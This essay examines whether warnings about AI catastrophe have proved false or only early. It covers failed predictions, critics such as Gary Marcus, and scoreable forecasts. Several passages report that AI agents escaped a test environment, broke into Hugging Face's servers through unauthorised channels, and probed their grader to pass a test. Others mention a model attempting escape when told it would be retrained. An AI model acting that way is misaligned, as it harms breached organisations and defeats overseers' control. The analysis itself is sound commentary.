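The Effective Altruism Forum writer who looked into railway madness also looked for failed warnings about AI. Several commentators, including the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, had said that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem, but the writer noticed that none cited a failed prediction. The writer then asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already been refuted.

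People cited The Future Society's threshold, GPT-2, and Yudkowsky, who has repeatedly declined to give dates. Someone also alleged that the protest group StopAI had once said any model above 10²³ operations risked causing extinction, then later removed the claim from its website. The writer couldn't confirm this but thought it was the most straightforward example of crying wolf. None of the replies met the writer's standard for a refuted prediction.

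This is weak evidence that such predictions are rare. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, many of the writer's followers already agreed with the writer, and the writer admitted to judging the replies by a high standard. If 20 suitable predictions existed and each had a 10 per cent chance of reaching the writer, there would still be a 12 per cent chance that none did.

The search missed at least one failed forecast. In a 2001 document, Yudkowsky's institute guessed that its own AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. This was more a hope than a warning at the time, but it bears on how well one of the best-known people to warn about AI judged timing.

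Commenters on the essay pointed to a different failing. One had helped run an experiment in which researchers told a model they would retrain it against its values, and it sometimes tried to escape. He complained that a popular account, AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, had made this sound like an escape in the wild. A second commenter defended the account because it had quoted the researchers almost word for word. A third replied that if someone drugged John to make him aggressive and announced only that John had tried to kill Sally, the announcement would be true but misleading. That seems right, and the writer could not have found this failing by searching for refuted predictions.

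Another commenter proposed checking one of the account's posts at random, which would be a better method than a public appeal.

### Marcus's charge and the dispute after Coxon

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, will become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that people who predicted AGI within two or three years gave the companies building it free publicity, which brought them money and made governments want their products. He also fears a "boy-who-cried-wolf situation" when real AGI arrives. Marcus wants much more work on safety and thinks even 10 or 20 years would not be a long time to prepare.

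His claim about credibility is a prediction about how audiences will behave, and so far the events of September 2026 don't fit it well. By Lichtenberg's count, Jacob Coxon's post followed at least four resignations or joint statements since 2023 with a similar message, mostly from more senior people. It drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024, and Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". If repeated warnings were wearing the public out, Coxon's post should have drawn less attention than Leike's.

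But Lichtenberg also explains why the size of an audience isn't evidence that a warning is true. Americans had turned against data centres earlier in the year, which made them more willing to listen. People also find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, whether it is true or false.

Some people did respond as Marcus feared. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull The Plug, Ioan Marc Jones (2026) dismissed Coxon's warning by listing the industry's failed predictions. Several of these were optimistic, such as Bill Gates's promise in 2004 to end spam within two years. They are a reason to distrust the dates technology executives predict, but they don't show that the industry tends to be alarmist.

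Coxon's best-known sentence was about what the people building AI believe, and Evan Hubinger confirmed that he and others do think AI could kill everyone. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts this as useful testimony about opinion inside the companies, but not as evidence that they are experts on how the rest of the world works. He says he has never seen anyone from that camp explain with any sophistication how a superintelligent machine with a motive would kill every human. It is fair to demand such an explanation from people who specifically predict extinction, though a disaster could kill far fewer people and still be the worst in history.

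According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he was worried about what the pressure to win would lead to later.

Days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the industry to slow the pace at which it makes models more capable. As quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

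Security specialists disagreed about whether this was plausible. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify, who called a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed out that an AI swarm needs expensive computing power, while an ordinary botnet runs on its victims' machines at little cost. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel thought swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. Madduluri and Dhamani could both be right, because doing that much damage wouldn't require control of the whole internet.

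### Agents acting outside their authorisation

Amodei based his warning largely on an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses when agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, OpenAI investigated and attributed most of the activity to an unreleased research model. The agents communicated through channels they weren't allowed to use and ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers.

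Investigators differ about why the agents did it. Hugging Face's team believes an agent went looking there for solutions to the test instead of doing the assigned task. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the program grading them worked. In either case, they were trying to succeed in the test by means nobody had authorised.

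This bears out a long-standing warning. In 2016 Amodei and several colleagues described "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Norbert Wiener had described much the same problem in 1960. The attack also supports Wiener's point about speed. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions that took place between 9 and 13 July, but OpenAI didn't detect unusual activity until 19 July.

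In August, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported that agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions during security tests. In September, Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported the fourth case of an Anthropic model entering another organisation's systems without permission.

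The total number of incidents is much less certain. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that companies and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, but that figure doesn't show how many were serious. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing but had publicly reported only 27 cases (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). No court has tested these allegations, and they don't mean that agents carried out 80 successful attacks.

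The incidents do not test the warning of extinction. The agents in the July attack were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards, nobody was hurt, and people regained control. The incidents should still raise a sceptic's estimate of the risk somewhat. Suppose incidents like these had a 90 per cent chance of appearing by now if AI is on course for catastrophe, and a 45 per cent chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio would be 2, and an initial 3 per cent probability of catastrophe would rise to about 6 per cent. Someone who thinks careless testing would have produced such incidents anyway should put the second figure close to the first and hardly change their estimate.

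### Forecasts of slow progress

Some forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent results in earlier forecasting contests, about AI and other risks. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute said recent test results suggested that the median expert on its current panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

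A model can pass an exam and still be unreliable at work, and faster progress doesn't necessarily mean greater danger. These errors therefore weaken only the reassurance that powerful AI is a long way off. They don't refute the view that powerful AI will arrive soon and be safe.

Marcus's claims have had mixed results. In the summer of 2025 he wrote that he was "hard-pressed to find any domain" in which language models truly act without human intervention. A year later, agents broke into a company and operated for days without human direction. He also predicted that developers wouldn't fix all the weaknesses he listed, including false statements and poor reasoning, within 24 to 36 months. That forecast remains open until the middle of 2028.

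Forecasters on the other side have overestimated the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in the scenario. At that rate, a development predicted to take two years would take about three. Few people on either side have published such evidence against their own forecasts.

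### False or only early

By December 2026, the main warnings stood as follows.

| Warning | What it was about | Date given | Probability given | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | Fake and abusive text | None | None | Early |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Loss of control, among other harms | None | None | Untested |
| Hinton, 2023 | AI smarter than people | 2028 to 2043 | None | Pending |
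| Coxon, 2026 | Extinction | End of the decade | None, only "could" | Pending |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | September 2036 | Over 10% | Pending |
| Amodei, 2026 | A swarm able to take over the internet | March to September 2027 | None | Pending |

A clear false alarm came in November from outside the field. After failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on television that an unnamed technology contact suspected superintelligence was the cause, though Mullin himself was 98 per cent sure the failures weren't cyberattacks. The organisations traced them to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation. Superintelligence hadn't caused the failures, so later events can't show that this warning was merely early.

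Most warnings about AI are harder to classify because, like Wiener's, they predict a danger that grows with capability. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes a January essay in which Amodei criticised the exaggerated language of 2023 and 2024 but said that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026". These views are consistent if the danger does grow with capability.

A simple model shows how reassuring the safe years should be. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI becomes catastrophic at one of the next ten steps in capability, with each step equally likely to be the dangerous one.

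| Steps passed safely | Chance that a dangerous step lies ahead | Chance that the next step is the dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 33% | 7% |
| 8 | 17% | 8% |
| 9 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

With each safe step, this person should worry less about AI overall but more about the next step. A sceptic could be right that every previous model was harmless while a warner is also right that the next one is the riskiest yet.

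In the last row, ten safe steps have refuted the model's warning. But if the warner then says the warning was only early, moves the danger to somewhere in the next ten steps, and keeps doing this, the estimate can stay at 50 per cent forever. Yudkowsky's position is open to this objection. He thinks an AI could begin improving itself and disempower humanity at almost any point, so no number of safe years clearly counts against him. He could still be right, but outsiders would have no way to find out in time.

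The forum writer accepted a limit of this kind, and few people who give warnings have offered their critics one so definite. The writer said it will be fair to say that AI safety advocates cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity hasn't appeared within ten years of the essay.

### What a scoreable warning would contain

Amodei's warning about the internet has gaps that are common in AI warnings. It gives a date but no probability, and it concerns what a swarm "could be capable of", so an uneventful 2027 wouldn't refute it. Testing the warning would also require an answer to Dhamani's question about what a takeover means.

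A warning that others could score might give a 5 per cent chance that, by 12 September 2027, AI agents acting without human direction will control at least a million devices for 30 days. An organisation outside the AI companies, named in the warning, would judge the result. These figures are only illustrations.

A testable warning would also have to say what happens if people act on it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the comparison of AI to a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what companies and governments choose to do. That is reasonable, but it would let him credit any good outcome to precautions. He could prevent this by giving two probabilities of disaster in advance, one if companies slow down and one if they don't, and by saying what would count as slowing down.

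The most useful part of such a warning would be a list of smaller events expected before the main one. In June Amodei wrote that biological risks might soon follow the risks to cybersecurity, with serious risks from AI autonomy perhaps not long after. If these stages had dates and probabilities, each could be scored separately. The warner would also name evidence that would lower the estimate, such as three more generations of models that, under independent monitoring, never leave their test environments.

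Sceptics could write forecasts in the same form. Marcus says that people needn't worry about extinction by 2030, which suggests he thinks it very unlikely. If he also gave a probability that agents will break into another company's systems before then, readers could compare his forecast with Hubinger's well before 2036.
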